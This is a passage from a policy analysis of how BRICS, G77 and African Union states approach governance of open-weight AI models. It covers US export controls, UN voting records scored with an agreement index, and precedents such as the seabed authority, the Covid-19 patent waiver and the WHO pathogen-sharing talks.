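India invites American cloud companies to build data centres and expects research cooperation and training in return. Jiang calls this exchanging "market for technology". The Indian government also wants its own foundation models so that the country relies less on the West. In February 2026 it planned to add 20,000 AI chips to the 38,000 it already offered start-ups, researchers and students. India cannot yet make such chips itself, so American export policy affects even its home-grown models.

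Open weights could save Indian developers much of the cost of training models from scratch. But the best open models are Chinese, and Jiang describes India as wary of dominant technological powers in both East and West. Cheap Chinese models also compete with Indian ones. India therefore has reasons to support open models in general but to avoid running its own public services on DeepSeek or Qwen.

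When India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi criticised countries and companies that develop AI behind closed doors and said AI should be a "global public good". The summit's declaration, reproduced in *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026), is much more cautious about sharing. Its only reference to open source is to "Open-source AI applications and other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate".

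An application's code can be open even if the application sends every question to a closed model in California. The declaration also gives equal standing to "other accessible AI approaches," which would include a cheap subscription. It therefore supports open weights less than the text BRICS leaders had accepted seven months earlier, which encouraged "open foundational models."

On access, participants "recognise the importance" of making AI resources more affordable and "take note" of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which they describe as voluntary and non-binding. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the short text. Under security, they recognise industry-led voluntary measures and "appropriate policy frameworks" but propose no limits on releases.

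This caution allowed rivals to sign. Bhavsar lists the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom among 88 signatory countries and international organisations. A later count in CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* gives 91, including the International Fund for Agricultural Development, so the number of governments is smaller than either total. The United States and the United Kingdom had not signed the Paris declaration a year earlier. India gained their signatures with a text that did not require anyone to share or withhold models.

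The Indian government also obtained the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, in which Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and leading Indian developers agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how AI affects jobs and skills, and to improve how they test their models in languages such as India's 22 scheduled ones. The commitments don't cover publishing model weights, but they are useful to a government that expects its citizens to use American models for some time, however India's own models fare.

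### Chips for the Gulf, on American terms

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have money and energy but cannot make advanced chips. They have signed agreements with Washington that give them American technology in return for strict security standards and scrutiny of their trade.

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and that the Abu Dhabi company would use Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. According to Jiang, the Biden administration required G42 to give up equipment from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, travelled to the Emirates twice and said "you cannot be both in China's camp and our camp". The Emirates and China are both BRICS members, but G42 had to remove Chinese technology to get the chips it wanted.

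A Microsoft executive told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, that the Emirates would find it increasingly hard to return to Huawei's systems even if they wanted to, because moving between cloud platforms is expensive. Gulf investors also see a risk in relying on the United States. Jiang reports that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund and the Emirati fund MGX put clauses in their contracts in case US restrictions change.

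A Gulf government that needs an American licence for its next shipment of equipment would be cautious about leading a campaign against an American proposal on model releases, even though the conditions on G42 covered equipment, not models, and a Chinese open-weight model can run on American chips. The Gulf states also have less at stake than China, because a country that sells computing power can earn money from both open and closed models. Saudi Arabia drafted a law in 2025 to attract other countries' data to its data centres, and the Emirates hope to become a similar hub.

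### Sanctioned states and those looking for alternatives

Russia and Iran have the most practical need for model weights they can keep. Since 2022, Western governments have largely cut Russia off from the best Nvidia and AMD chips. The Russian state has put billions of roubles into domestic replacements and worked with Sberbank and Yandex on national cloud platforms. Iranian firms develop models with Russian research teams.

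An authority that stopped developers from publishing the strongest models would deprive both countries of the best Chinese weights, and neither government could expect controlled access in exchange. But Russia officially aims for independence in hardware, software and algorithms. Relying on DeepSeek would replace a Western supplier with a Chinese one, so Russian officials may see it as a stopgap.

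Brazil, South Africa and Egypt can still choose between suppliers. Brazil has agreements with European and American technology companies but also wants BRICS and the G20 to share computing power. Its strict data protection law limits what data can leave the country, so a model that runs inside Brazil fits it better than one on a server abroad. South Africa wants to build computing networks with other developing countries, and its data policy includes "open-source mutual aid networks". Egypt has invested in AI parks with Chinese companies, partly to avoid Western export controls.

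These three countries are interested in open models simply as users. They have no frontier developer to protect and, so far, no arrangement with Washington like the Gulf's. They could also accept restrictions on the few most dangerous models without losing much, provided they kept access to the smaller ones and received something in return.

### How American rules divide the members

The US government widened these differences in January 2025 with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted countries into three tiers. China, Russia and Iran were in the most restricted tier, while nearly all other BRICS members were in the middle tier and could buy advanced chips within limits. Middle-tier governments had a clear incentive to show Washington that their chips would not end up in China.

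The framework also required exporters to get a licence before sending an AI model's weights abroad if training had taken more than a set number of operations, with exceptions for US allies, according to Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025). The Commerce Department withdrew the framework in May 2025 but soon found other ways to control chips and models.

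In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent an order by letter to one company, Anthropic, instead of using a worldwide system of tiers. In response, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order: a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and a power to tell a company that particular exports need a licence. The department could presumably use either again. India and the Emirates lost access along with everyone else, which showed them that good relations with Washington don't guarantee a supply of American models.

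A further rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries because they could not import them. Data centre owners must now choose between those customers and easy access to chips, which is a problem for any Gulf state that hopes to rent computing power to the whole world.

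The rule could also reduce the supply of open models, since the companies that publish most of them would have less computing power to train new ones. Countries such as Brazil or South Africa would then have fewer open models to use, even though the rule is not aimed at them. American pressure thus gives BRICS members a shared complaint, but China has to build its own chips to get around it, while the Emirates can negotiate.

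China also negotiates with the United States. In September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, AsiaOne reported. If that dialogue ever covered the publication of model weights, the other BRICS members would be absent from talks about models they download.

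## How member states vote when AI texts go to a roll call

Any member of the UN General Assembly can ask for a recorded vote, in which each government votes yes or no, abstains, or stays away. The Assembly has voted on the members of its scientific panel on AI and on several military uses of AI, and in November 2026 one of its committees voted on a Russian draft about AI governance. These votes are the best available test of whether the blocs vote together when somebody opposes a text, because BRICS and G77 declarations do not show how many members had doubts. The Assembly has held no recorded vote specifically on publishing model weights.

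### The scientific panel, February 2026

The Assembly created the panel, which assesses research on civilian AI, without a vote in August 2025. On 12 February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote on the appointment of the panel's 40 members. The US delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Adopting a text without a vote therefore proves little about whether member states agree on it.

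The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay, a G77 member, voted against. Tunisia, which belongs to the G77 and the AU, abstained. Ukraine also abstained, and its delegate objected to the expert Russia had nominated. No BRICS member opposed the list or abstained.

Paraguay voted against a UN body that studies AI but supported open-source AI at the UN's Open Source Week, so its vote is not evidence that it opposes open models.

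Far more governments were missing from the vote than dissented. The recorded votes total 121, so 72 of the UN's 193 members were missing, compared with 16 in some of the Assembly's votes on AI two months earlier. The G77 and China have about 133 votes, which leaves only about 60 members outside the group, so at least a dozen of the missing states must have belonged to it.

The real number was probably above fifty. Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the European Union and 15 other countries. If all of these countries except Ukraine voted yes, they cast 41 of the 117 yes votes, and everyone else cast only 76. The UN's summary names only the four dissenters, so it doesn't show how many of the absentees were African or belonged to BRICS.

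Absence is weak evidence of opposition. Some delegations are too small to attend everything, and a state that owes two full years of UN contributions loses its vote. Ghana, Togo, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, all G77 members, had just paid enough to drop below that limit. By comparison, on a 2024 autonomous weapons resolution, Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada voted yes only in the full Assembly, a month after the committee stage, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. Still, if more than fifty members of the group missed a vote that its chair publicly regretted, the G77 cannot count on all its members' votes even for a text it supports.

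### Weapons and military AI, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 the Assembly has voted every year on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human decision. The resolution won 152 votes in 2023, 166 in 2024 and 164 in 2025. The latest count is 163, apparently from the 2026 committee stage, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on such weapons. Support has hardly changed since 2024.

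Two newer resolutions cover AI in the military generally and AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the results for December 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists the dissenters on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Sorted by bloc, with Egypt, Ethiopia and South Africa counted in both BRICS and Africa, the votes were as follows:

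| Vote in the full Assembly | Yes–no–abstain | BRICS members not in favour | African states not in favour | Other G77 members not in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166–3–15 | Against: Russia. Abstained: China, India, Iran, Saudi Arabia | None | Against: North Korea. Abstained: Fiji, Nicaragua, Syria |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164–6–7 | Against: Russia. Abstained: China, Iran, Saudi Arabia | Against: Burundi | Against: North Korea. Abstained: Argentina, Nicaragua |
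| Military AI, 2025 | 167–5–5 | Against: Russia. Abstained: Iran, Saudi Arabia | Against: Burundi | Against: North Korea. Abstained: Argentina, Nicaragua |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118–9–44 | Against: Russia. Abstentions not listed | Against: Burundi, Central African Republic. Abstentions not listed | Against: Argentina, North Korea. Abstentions not listed |
| Scientific panel, 2026 | 117–2–2 | None | Abstained: Tunisia | Against: Paraguay |

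Russia has opposed the resolution on autonomous weapons from the start. In the 2023 committee debate, its delegate announced a vote against the whole draft and several separate paragraphs, according to a United Nations record. Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained in all three votes for which the abstentions are listed. India was no longer among the abstainers in 2025, so it either voted yes or did not vote. China abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution but not on the military AI resolution, in which the Assembly decided only to hold informal exchanges in Geneva.

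Human Rights Watch notes that many of the states that opposed the 2024 resolution or abstained have invested heavily in military AI. African governments voted for it nearly unanimously, but few of them make such weapons, so most gave up nothing by voting yes. A vote on releasing models would probably follow a similar pattern, with China in the position of the weapon makers.

The Assembly restricted little in these resolutions. On autonomous weapons, it encouraged governments to complete the elements of a possible agreement, "with a view to future negotiations". Its reasons included the danger of proliferation to "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Supporters of controls on releasing model weights have a similar worry. But a government that wants to keep weapons away from armed groups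 may object when an international body tells its universities which models they can download.

The Assembly used its strictest language on nuclear command, where it "demanded" that humans keep control, and this resolution received by far the least support. The weak support may have had less to do with AI than with nuclear weapons. On the same day, the Assembly voted 119 to 45, with 12 abstentions, to back the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Governments that reject the treaty, or rely on an ally's nuclear weapons, had reasons to abstain on nuclear command whatever they thought of AI. BRICS was divided on this resolution too. Brazil and Indonesia co-sponsored the draft, according to the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, while Russia voted against it.

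A large majority in the Assembly does not produce a rule. More than 160 states had voted for faster progress on regulating autonomous weapons. In November 2026, governments at UN talks in Geneva agreed to develop regulations by 2028, but Russia's opposition weakened the outcome, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### The agreement index

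Researchers who study parliaments use an agreement index to measure how united a group is in a vote. If Y, N and A are the numbers of its members that vote yes, vote no and abstain, the formula is:

agreement index = [max(Y, N, A) − ½(Y + N + A − max(Y, N, A))] ÷ (Y + N + A)

The formula takes the number of members in the largest camp, subtracts half the number outside it, and divides the result by the total number that took part. A unanimous group scores 1, a group split into two equal camps scores 0.25, and a group split equally three ways scores 0.

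In the 2024 vote on autonomous weapons, for example, Russia voted against and four more of today's eleven BRICS members abstained. If the other six (Brazil, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates) all voted yes, they were the largest camp. Subtracting half of the five members outside that camp from the six in it, then dividing by eleven, gives an index of (6 − 2.5) ÷ 11, or 0.32.

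The other figures are based on the same assumption, that members not listed as opposing or abstaining voted yes. The AU has 54 votes because the Sahrawi Republic is not a UN member. The last column covers the whole G77 and China, including its African and BRICS members.

| Vote | BRICS (11 votes) | AU (54 votes) | G77 and China (about 133 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
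| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Military AI, 2025 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | At most 0.86 | At most 0.94 | At most 0.95 |
| Scientific panel, 2026 | 1.00 | At most 0.97 | At most 0.98 |

The scores for the nuclear command vote are upper limits, because any of the 44 abstentions that came from a bloc's members would lower its score. If the ten BRICS members other than Russia had split evenly between yes and abstention, the bloc would have scored only 0.18. The scores for the panel vote are uncertain because some states were absent, but the absences make little difference. If only 25 African states took part, the AU would still score 0.94 with Tunisia's abstention.

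A few absences matter more in a bloc as small as BRICS. If India had missed the 2025 vote on autonomous weapons, the BRICS score would have been 0.40 instead of 0.45. Even so, absences are unlikely to explain such a wide gap between BRICS and the AU. BRICS scored highest on the panel, which issues no binding rules, and lowest on autonomous weapons, which some of its members may want to build.

The index is harsh on BRICS in one respect, since it treats an abstention as being as far from a yes as a vote against. Four of the five BRICS members that withheld support in 2024 abstained, which at the UN often means that a government has reservations but will not oppose the text. The index also does not reflect which way a group votes, so a bloc that unanimously opposed a text would score 1.

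The BRICS leaders' 2025 guidelines cover only civilian AI, so the military votes are not a fair test of them either. The members may be more united on civilian AI than on weapons. The panel vote is consistent with that, but it was an easy vote for governments that had already accepted the panel.

### Russia's draft on AI governance, November 2026

In late November 2026, the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic development, approved a Russian draft resolution on civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives the same votes for and against but 42 abstentions.

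Much of the draft resolution should have appealed to the G77. Aleshin (2026) reported in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*, for the Russian state outlet Vesti, that the sponsors wanted wider access to AI for developing countries and opposed a monopoly by selected states or companies. The draft also included support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and a passage on protecting human rights throughout the life of an AI system. It excluded military uses.

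The group split anyway. Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored the draft, Paraguay voted against it and Zambia abstained. The totals show that many others withheld their support:

- Russia, its co-sponsor Belarus, and Mexico supported the draft and are outside the G77. At most 76 of the 79 yes votes can have come from the G77 and China.
- Between 99 and 104 countries voted against or abstained, depending on whose count is right. Even if all the other 57 countries outside the group were among them, at least 42 G77 members were too.

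Given these limits, the agreement index of the G77 and China is at most 0.47, about half the group's score on autonomous weapons. The published totals are not enough to calculate a separate figure for BRICS or the AU.

Low attendance cannot explain this, since between 178 and 183 countries took part. At the same meeting, 134 countries voted for a resolution on trade and development, which is about the number of votes the G77 and China hold. Russia's sponsorship may have put some governments off, but it is unlikely to be the whole reason, because in December 2025, 123 countries had supported a resolution urging work on a space weapons treaty drafted by China and Russia.

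Many of the reported objections were about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft tried to influence another UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Mexico voted yes but asked governments to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Some developing countries may also have thought that a contested Russian text would harm two institutions they had spent months negotiating.

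The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. If these included open-source AI, this was the closest the UN has come to a vote on openness. Russia's deputy permanent representative, Dmitry Chumakov, saw the result as support from states that wanted a digital future not dictated by certain countries and corporations. Well over fifty developing countries did not vote for the draft, more likely because they did not want to side with Russia against the West than because they opposed such a future. They probably agreed with much of the content.

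The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December 2026. A repeat of the 79 to 57 vote would pass an ordinary resolution but fall short of the two-thirds majority that the Assembly requires on important questions. Some abstainers might be persuaded. Zambia said that developing countries had no secured funding to take part properly in the second Global Dialogue, an objection that donors could resolve by funding their participation.

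## Earlier bargaining over technology: seabed mining, vaccine patents and pathogen samples

Developing countries have bargained over other countries' technology for more than fifty years, mostly through the G77 and the African Group, which also speak for them on AI. Their longest negotiation, over deep seabed mining, produced an international licensing body fairly similar to a release authority. More recently they tried to suspend patents on Covid-19 products, and they are now trying to trade samples of dangerous viruses for vaccines. They have usually had more votes than their opponents, but have done best when they also had something richer countries needed.

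### The Seabed Authority, 1967 to 1982

In a 1967 speech, Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed declaring the metal-rich nodules on the deep ocean floor the common heritage of mankind. The General Assembly did so in 1970, adding that nobody could exploit them outside an international regime, which governments would set up by treaty. Treves explains in *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* that the number of independent states had doubled in the decade before the speech, and that the new governments distrusted the existing law of the sea. They were numerous enough to demand a new treaty, though few could have mined the seabed themselves.

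Delegates from 160 states negotiated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea from 1973 to 1982. They worked by consensus and treated the whole law of the sea as one package, so a government could accept a clause it disliked because it gained from others. The package included an International Seabed Authority that would license mining. Each applicant had to propose an area large enough for two mines, and the Authority would reserve half of it for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise.

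Contractors also had to sell or license their technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if it could not find suitable equipment and know-how on the open market. If another company owned the technology, the contractor could not use it without that company's written promise to offer it to the Enterprise on the same terms. A contractor that broke these terms could lose its licence to mine. The duty would last until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

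The Enterprise would have paid for the technology it received, so the dispute was mainly about compulsion. In his 1982 proclamation, US President Ronald Reagan listed the "mandatory transfer of private technology" among his six reasons for refusing to sign the convention. *The Transfer of Technology under the Implementation Agreement* (Stoll, 1995) links the clause to the New International Economic Order, the G77's programme for changing the rules of the world economy. The group also wanted a worldwide code of conduct on technology transfer and easier compulsory licensing of patents, and the seabed clauses could have served as a model. Industrial countries therefore had reasons to resist that went well beyond mining.

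By 1981 delegates had agreed by consensus on most of the convention, but Reagan's election changed the American position on the seabed. Eleven countries proposed a compromise between the United States and the G77. According to a United Nations record, a letter from the head of the US delegation convinced Peru's delegate that a vote was unavoidable. Canada's delegate was still recommending the compromise after that.

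On 30 April 1982 the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States and Israel both voted against it, though Israel did so because the convention gave standing to the Palestine Liberation Organization, according to JTA's *Israel and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea*. Multinational Monitor's *Law of the Sea "No" From U.S. Burns U.N* (1982) reported that the American position disturbed even some mining companies, perhaps because they wanted a legal title that other countries would recognise.

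### How the industrial countries got their terms, 1990 to 1994

The convention needed sixty ratifications to enter into force, and developing countries could supply them on their own. But the Authority would then have overseen an industry that few of them could start, and most of the governments whose companies had the money and equipment would have been outside it. For the industrial countries, the problem was that the convention would take effect on terms they had rejected.

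The UN Secretary-General began informal talks in July 1990. Governments held fifteen rounds, and between 75 and 90 delegations attended the later ones. The sixtieth ratification came on 16 November 1993, so the convention would enter into force exactly a year later. This gave the talks "a sense of urgency", according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*, and negotiators finished in June 1994.

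The G77's ratifications helped bring about a deal, but the group's bargaining position had weakened. Commercial mining was no longer expected until the next century, many governments had moved towards free markets, and, as Stoll notes, world trade talks had strengthened intellectual property rights. The technology-transfer duty the group was defending was also easier to give up because no company would have to fulfil it for many years.

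The United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* cancelled the duty. The Enterprise and developing countries now have to seek mining technology "on the open market" or through joint ventures. If they cannot obtain it, the Authority can ask contractors and their governments to help, on commercial terms and with protection for intellectual property. Governments also no longer have to pay for the Enterprise's first mine.

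They changed the voting rules as well. Every member has a vote in the Authority's Assembly, where developing countries are in the majority. But on most important matters the Assembly can act only on recommendations from a 36-member Council, and if it rejects one, it has to send it back. The Council decides questions of substance by a two-thirds majority when it cannot reach consensus, and a majority in any one of four groups, called chambers, can block the decision:

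| Members of the Council | Seats | Votes that block a decision, if everyone votes |
|---|---|---|
| Large consumers or importers of the minerals | 4 | 3 |
| States with the largest investments in seabed mining | 4 | 3 |
| Major exporters of the same minerals, at least two of them developing countries | 4 | 3 |
| Developing countries with special interests, together with those that hold regional seats | 6, plus some of the 18 regional seats | More than half of the chamber |
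| Other holders of regional seats | The rest of the 18 | No chamber of their own |

Three large consumers can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members support. The agreement also offers a consumer's seat to the country with the largest economy in 1994, the United States, if it joins. Developing countries received a veto through their own chamber, but they were divided. Some hoped to profit from seabed mining, while others already exported the same metals mined on land and had reason to fear the competition.

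The rule on licences is even more favourable to mining companies. When the Authority's technical commission recommends a mining plan, the Council has to approve it unless two-thirds of its members, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it, so two votes in a chamber of four are enough to save the plan. If the Council doesn't decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan passes automatically. Under the same rule, a release authority would have to let a company publish its model unless users and developers agreed to stop it.

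The General Assembly adopted the agreement on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions and 56 members not voting. Russia, which had complained that negotiators left out several of its proposals, abstained. The other ten of today's eleven BRICS members and the United States voted in favour, according to the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994). Five Latin American countries and Thailand also abstained, so some developing countries were discontented, but there was no organised resistance.

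The new agreement also needed forty states to join before it could enter into force, including at least seven of the early investors in seabed mining, five of them developed countries. It entered into force in July 1996. By 2008 the convention had 154 member states. The concessions had brought in most industrial countries, but not the United States, which had led the opposition and which Treves named as the most important state still missing.

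Developing countries were more successful over fishing. The same convention lets a coastal state demand training and fishing technology from foreign fleets in return for access to its waters, and few governments disputed this clause. Stoll quotes another lawyer as saying that developing countries usually asked for technology transfer where they controlled a resource and had "something to offer in exchange". Nobody owned the deep seabed, so there they could offer only their votes and ratifications.

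### The Covid-19 patent waiver, 2020 to 2022

On 2 October 2020 India and South Africa submitted a proposal titled *Waiver from Certain Provisions of the TRIPS Agreement* to the World Trade Organization (WTO). TRIPS is the WTO agreement that requires members to protect patents, copyright and other intellectual property. The two governments wanted to exempt members from some of these duties for Covid-19 products until most of the world's population was immune.

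WTO members debated the proposal for three hours on 16 October. Knowledge Ecology International, which campaigns on access to medicines, records in *WTO TRIPS Council (October 2020)* (2020) that Tanzania supported it for the African Group and Chad for the least developed countries. The European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Australia, Norway and Switzerland rejected it, and so did Brazil. China welcomed it but wanted clarification, and so did Nigeria and Senegal, even though Tanzania had just spoken for the African Group.

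Four BRICS members thus took three positions on a proposal that two of them had written. After the meeting, the medical charity MSF counted 99 countries in support, but the WTO works by consensus, so a few opponents could block it.

They argued that TRIPS already let governments issue compulsory licences, which allow a manufacturer to make a patented product without the owner's consent. South Africa replied that governments had to issue these licences one product at a time and mainly for their own markets, which did not help countries without factories. It added that the EU and the United States had pressured countries that used such licences or passed laws allowing them. It also said that rich countries with 13% of the world's population had reserved 51% of the promised doses of the leading vaccines.

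A revised proposal followed in May 2021. *From Necessity to Flexibility* lists the African Group, the least developed countries and Indonesia among its sponsors, but not China, Brazil or Russia. Lacenere points out in *WTO Authorizes Partial TRIPS Waiver For Covid-19 Vaccines* that the Biden administration supported a waiver for vaccines but did not mention tests or medicines. American support divided the waiver's opponents, but it also made a narrower deal more likely.

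South Centre's *TRIPS Waiver* (2022) counts 65 sponsors and more than 100 supporters by the end, and almost 20 months between the request and the decision. WTO ministers adopted the WTO's *Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022) on 17 June 2022, working largely from a European Union text:

| | Proposal of October 2020 | Decision of June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Vaccines, medicines, tests, masks, ventilators and other Covid-19 products | Covid-19 vaccines |
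| Rights affected | Patents, copyright, industrial designs and trade secrets | Patents |
| Who could use it | All WTO members | Developing countries |
| Method | Suspension of WTO duties | Easier compulsory licences, with payment to the patent owner |
| Duration | Until most of the world's population was immune | Five years |

The main change let a developing country export any share of the vaccines it made under a compulsory licence, but only to other developing countries. SIPLA's *Position Statement of 5 July 2022* (2022), from a research initiative of Germany's Max Planck Society, found no other substantive change to the law. Knowledge Ecology International's *The June 17, 2022 WTO Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022) called the result "a narrow and temporary exception to an export restriction, not a waiver".

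The ministers also encouraged developing countries that could already make Covid-19 vaccines to promise not to use the decision. These countries included India, which had proposed the waiver, and China. The request therefore applied to the countries best able to export vaccines under the new rule.

Governments that use the decision must notify the WTO, and none is known to have used it. The worst shortages were over by mid-2022. Members also missed their six-month deadline for deciding whether to extend the decision to tests and medicines. Think Global Health, an American health policy publication, wrote that the decision "bears little resemblance to the original proposal".

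The coalition had a strong moral case and many votes, but its opponents needed nothing from it. Even the full waiver would have given manufacturers only legal permission to make the vaccines. The companies that already made them would still have decided whether to explain how, and without that help a new factory might have taken a long time to produce anything.

### Pathogen samples for vaccines, 2025 to 2026

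Developing countries have more to offer in the talks on pathogens. Vaccine makers need samples of a new virus, or its genetic sequence, as early as possible, and an outbreak may well begin in a country that cannot afford the vaccine. South Africa complained at the WTO in 2020 that rich countries had received priority when avian flu re-emerged in 2004, and had bought almost all the vaccine against another flu pandemic in 2009.

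In December 2021, governments decided to negotiate a Pandemic Agreement. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted it at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO. They left the hardest part, Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS), for an annex. The agreement opens for signature only after the Assembly adopts that annex, so a dispute over pathogen samples can hold up the whole treaty.

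In the WHO Pandemic Agreement, governments promised to rapidly share both pathogens and the benefits of using them "on an equal footing", but they disagree about how to enforce this. In December 2025 more than 80 states, mostly from the African Group and a coalition called the Group for Equity, submitted draft contracts that would bind companies to share benefits from the moment they received a sample or sequence. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, written for Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, lists Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa among the Group for Equity's 33 members. Brazil and China had stayed out of the patent coalition, so the developing countries are better organised this time.

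The European Union and other industrial countries objected to imposing full contracts at the earliest stages of research. They said this could slow the work, burden small companies and encourage researchers to go around the system. When the talks resumed in July 2026, the two sides presented competing models:

- **The African Group's model:** Countries that provide samples keep control over them and over the raw data. Users get access through a network of national and regional institutions, without sending the data to a central store, and take on legal duties early.
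- **The European Union's model:** Existing laboratories and databases continue under shared rules, with different conditions for different kinds of access. The aim is to get as many participants as possible.

Both models include binding contracts, a laboratory network coordinated by the WHO and a permanent identifier linking each sample to any sequences that scientists derive from it. The contracts are a partial victory for the developing countries. When the Assembly extended the talks in May 2026, it told negotiators to prepare "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO". Buder thinks this leaves less room for companies to share benefits voluntarily.

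The annex is already late. The WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026), sent from Geneva and Brasília in June, urged governments to finish it. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that in September negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", and some delegations saw no reason to hurry. After another round in November, governments reaffirmed that they would finish in time for the May 2027 Assembly, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). If they do, the agreement and its annex will have taken almost five and a half years to settle.

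Samples may give the coalition less power than it hopes. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing for Knowledge Ecology International, Love (2026) argues that countries do not share pathogens exclusively and that manufacturers can find other sources. It may also be impossible to prove that a company used a particular sequence. Love, who supports wider access to medicines, proposes imposing the duties when a manufacturer applies to sell its vaccine, because a government can refuse permission regardless of where the company got its data.

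### What carries over to model weights

If governments created a release authority, its voting rules would probably look more like the Seabed Authority's 1994 rules than those agreed in 1982. Developing countries had enough ratifications to create the Seabed Authority, but they had to give investors and consumers special voting rights before most industrial countries would join. The United States and China would presumably ask for at least as much from a body with power over their companies.

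Compulsory technology transfer has a poor record. Governments cancelled the duty to transfer seabed mining technology before the Enterprise ever used it, and negotiators dropped the provisions on trade secrets from the vaccine patent waiver. The South Centre's demand for mandatory transfer of AI technology would meet the same objections from companies and their governments. Developing countries would need something comparable to fishing rights to bargain with if they are to get a better result.

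BRICS, G77 and African Union countries can bargain with data, minerals, sites for data centres and large numbers of customers. Data is a weak bargaining tool for much the same reason as pathogen samples, since developers have already copied much of it and can often find substitutes. Companies would find it harder to avoid a government's control over its market. A government could require a company to contribute computing power or training before selling AI services in the country, much as Love suggests for vaccines. This would work on a company that charges for access, but not on one that puts a model online for free and never seeks permission to sell it.

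Published AI models differ from the earlier cases mainly because another copy costs almost nothing. Mining equipment is expensive to reproduce, and a vaccine factory needs expertise that a patent does not fully provide. Developing countries can get published models without a technology transfer clause, as long as somebody keeps publishing them.

They would therefore start from a stronger position. On the seabed and on patents, they needed other governments to accept new duties or give up existing rights, and those governments could refuse. On open weights, the supporters of controls need agreement, and developers keep publishing models in the meantime. Delay would now favour users of open models, whereas in 2021 it favoured patent owners. Even the patent talks, the shortest of the three negotiations, lasted about three times as long as the longest estimate of how far open models trail closed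 ones in cyber capabilities.

But copying also makes it harder to attach conditions. WHO negotiators want to use contracts and identifiers to trace who received a virus sample and what they owe in return. Nobody has to sign anything to get published weights, so an authority could not easily require payment into a fund for poorer countries in exchange for access. It would have to settle those terms before publication, or keep the model on servers it could supervise.

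The pathogen talks are the closest match to AI in one respect, because a genetic sequence, like a model's weights, is a file that people can copy endlessly and that might help somebody do harm. In those talks, the African Group wants tighter control over access, and the European Union wants an easier system. In AI, African governments mostly want better access to technology that belongs to others. Both positions make sense for governments that want to be paid fairly for what they own and to pay a fair price for what they lack, but they suggest that these governments are not defending openness as a principle. An African country with a valuable model trained on its own health data might well want to keep the weights private.

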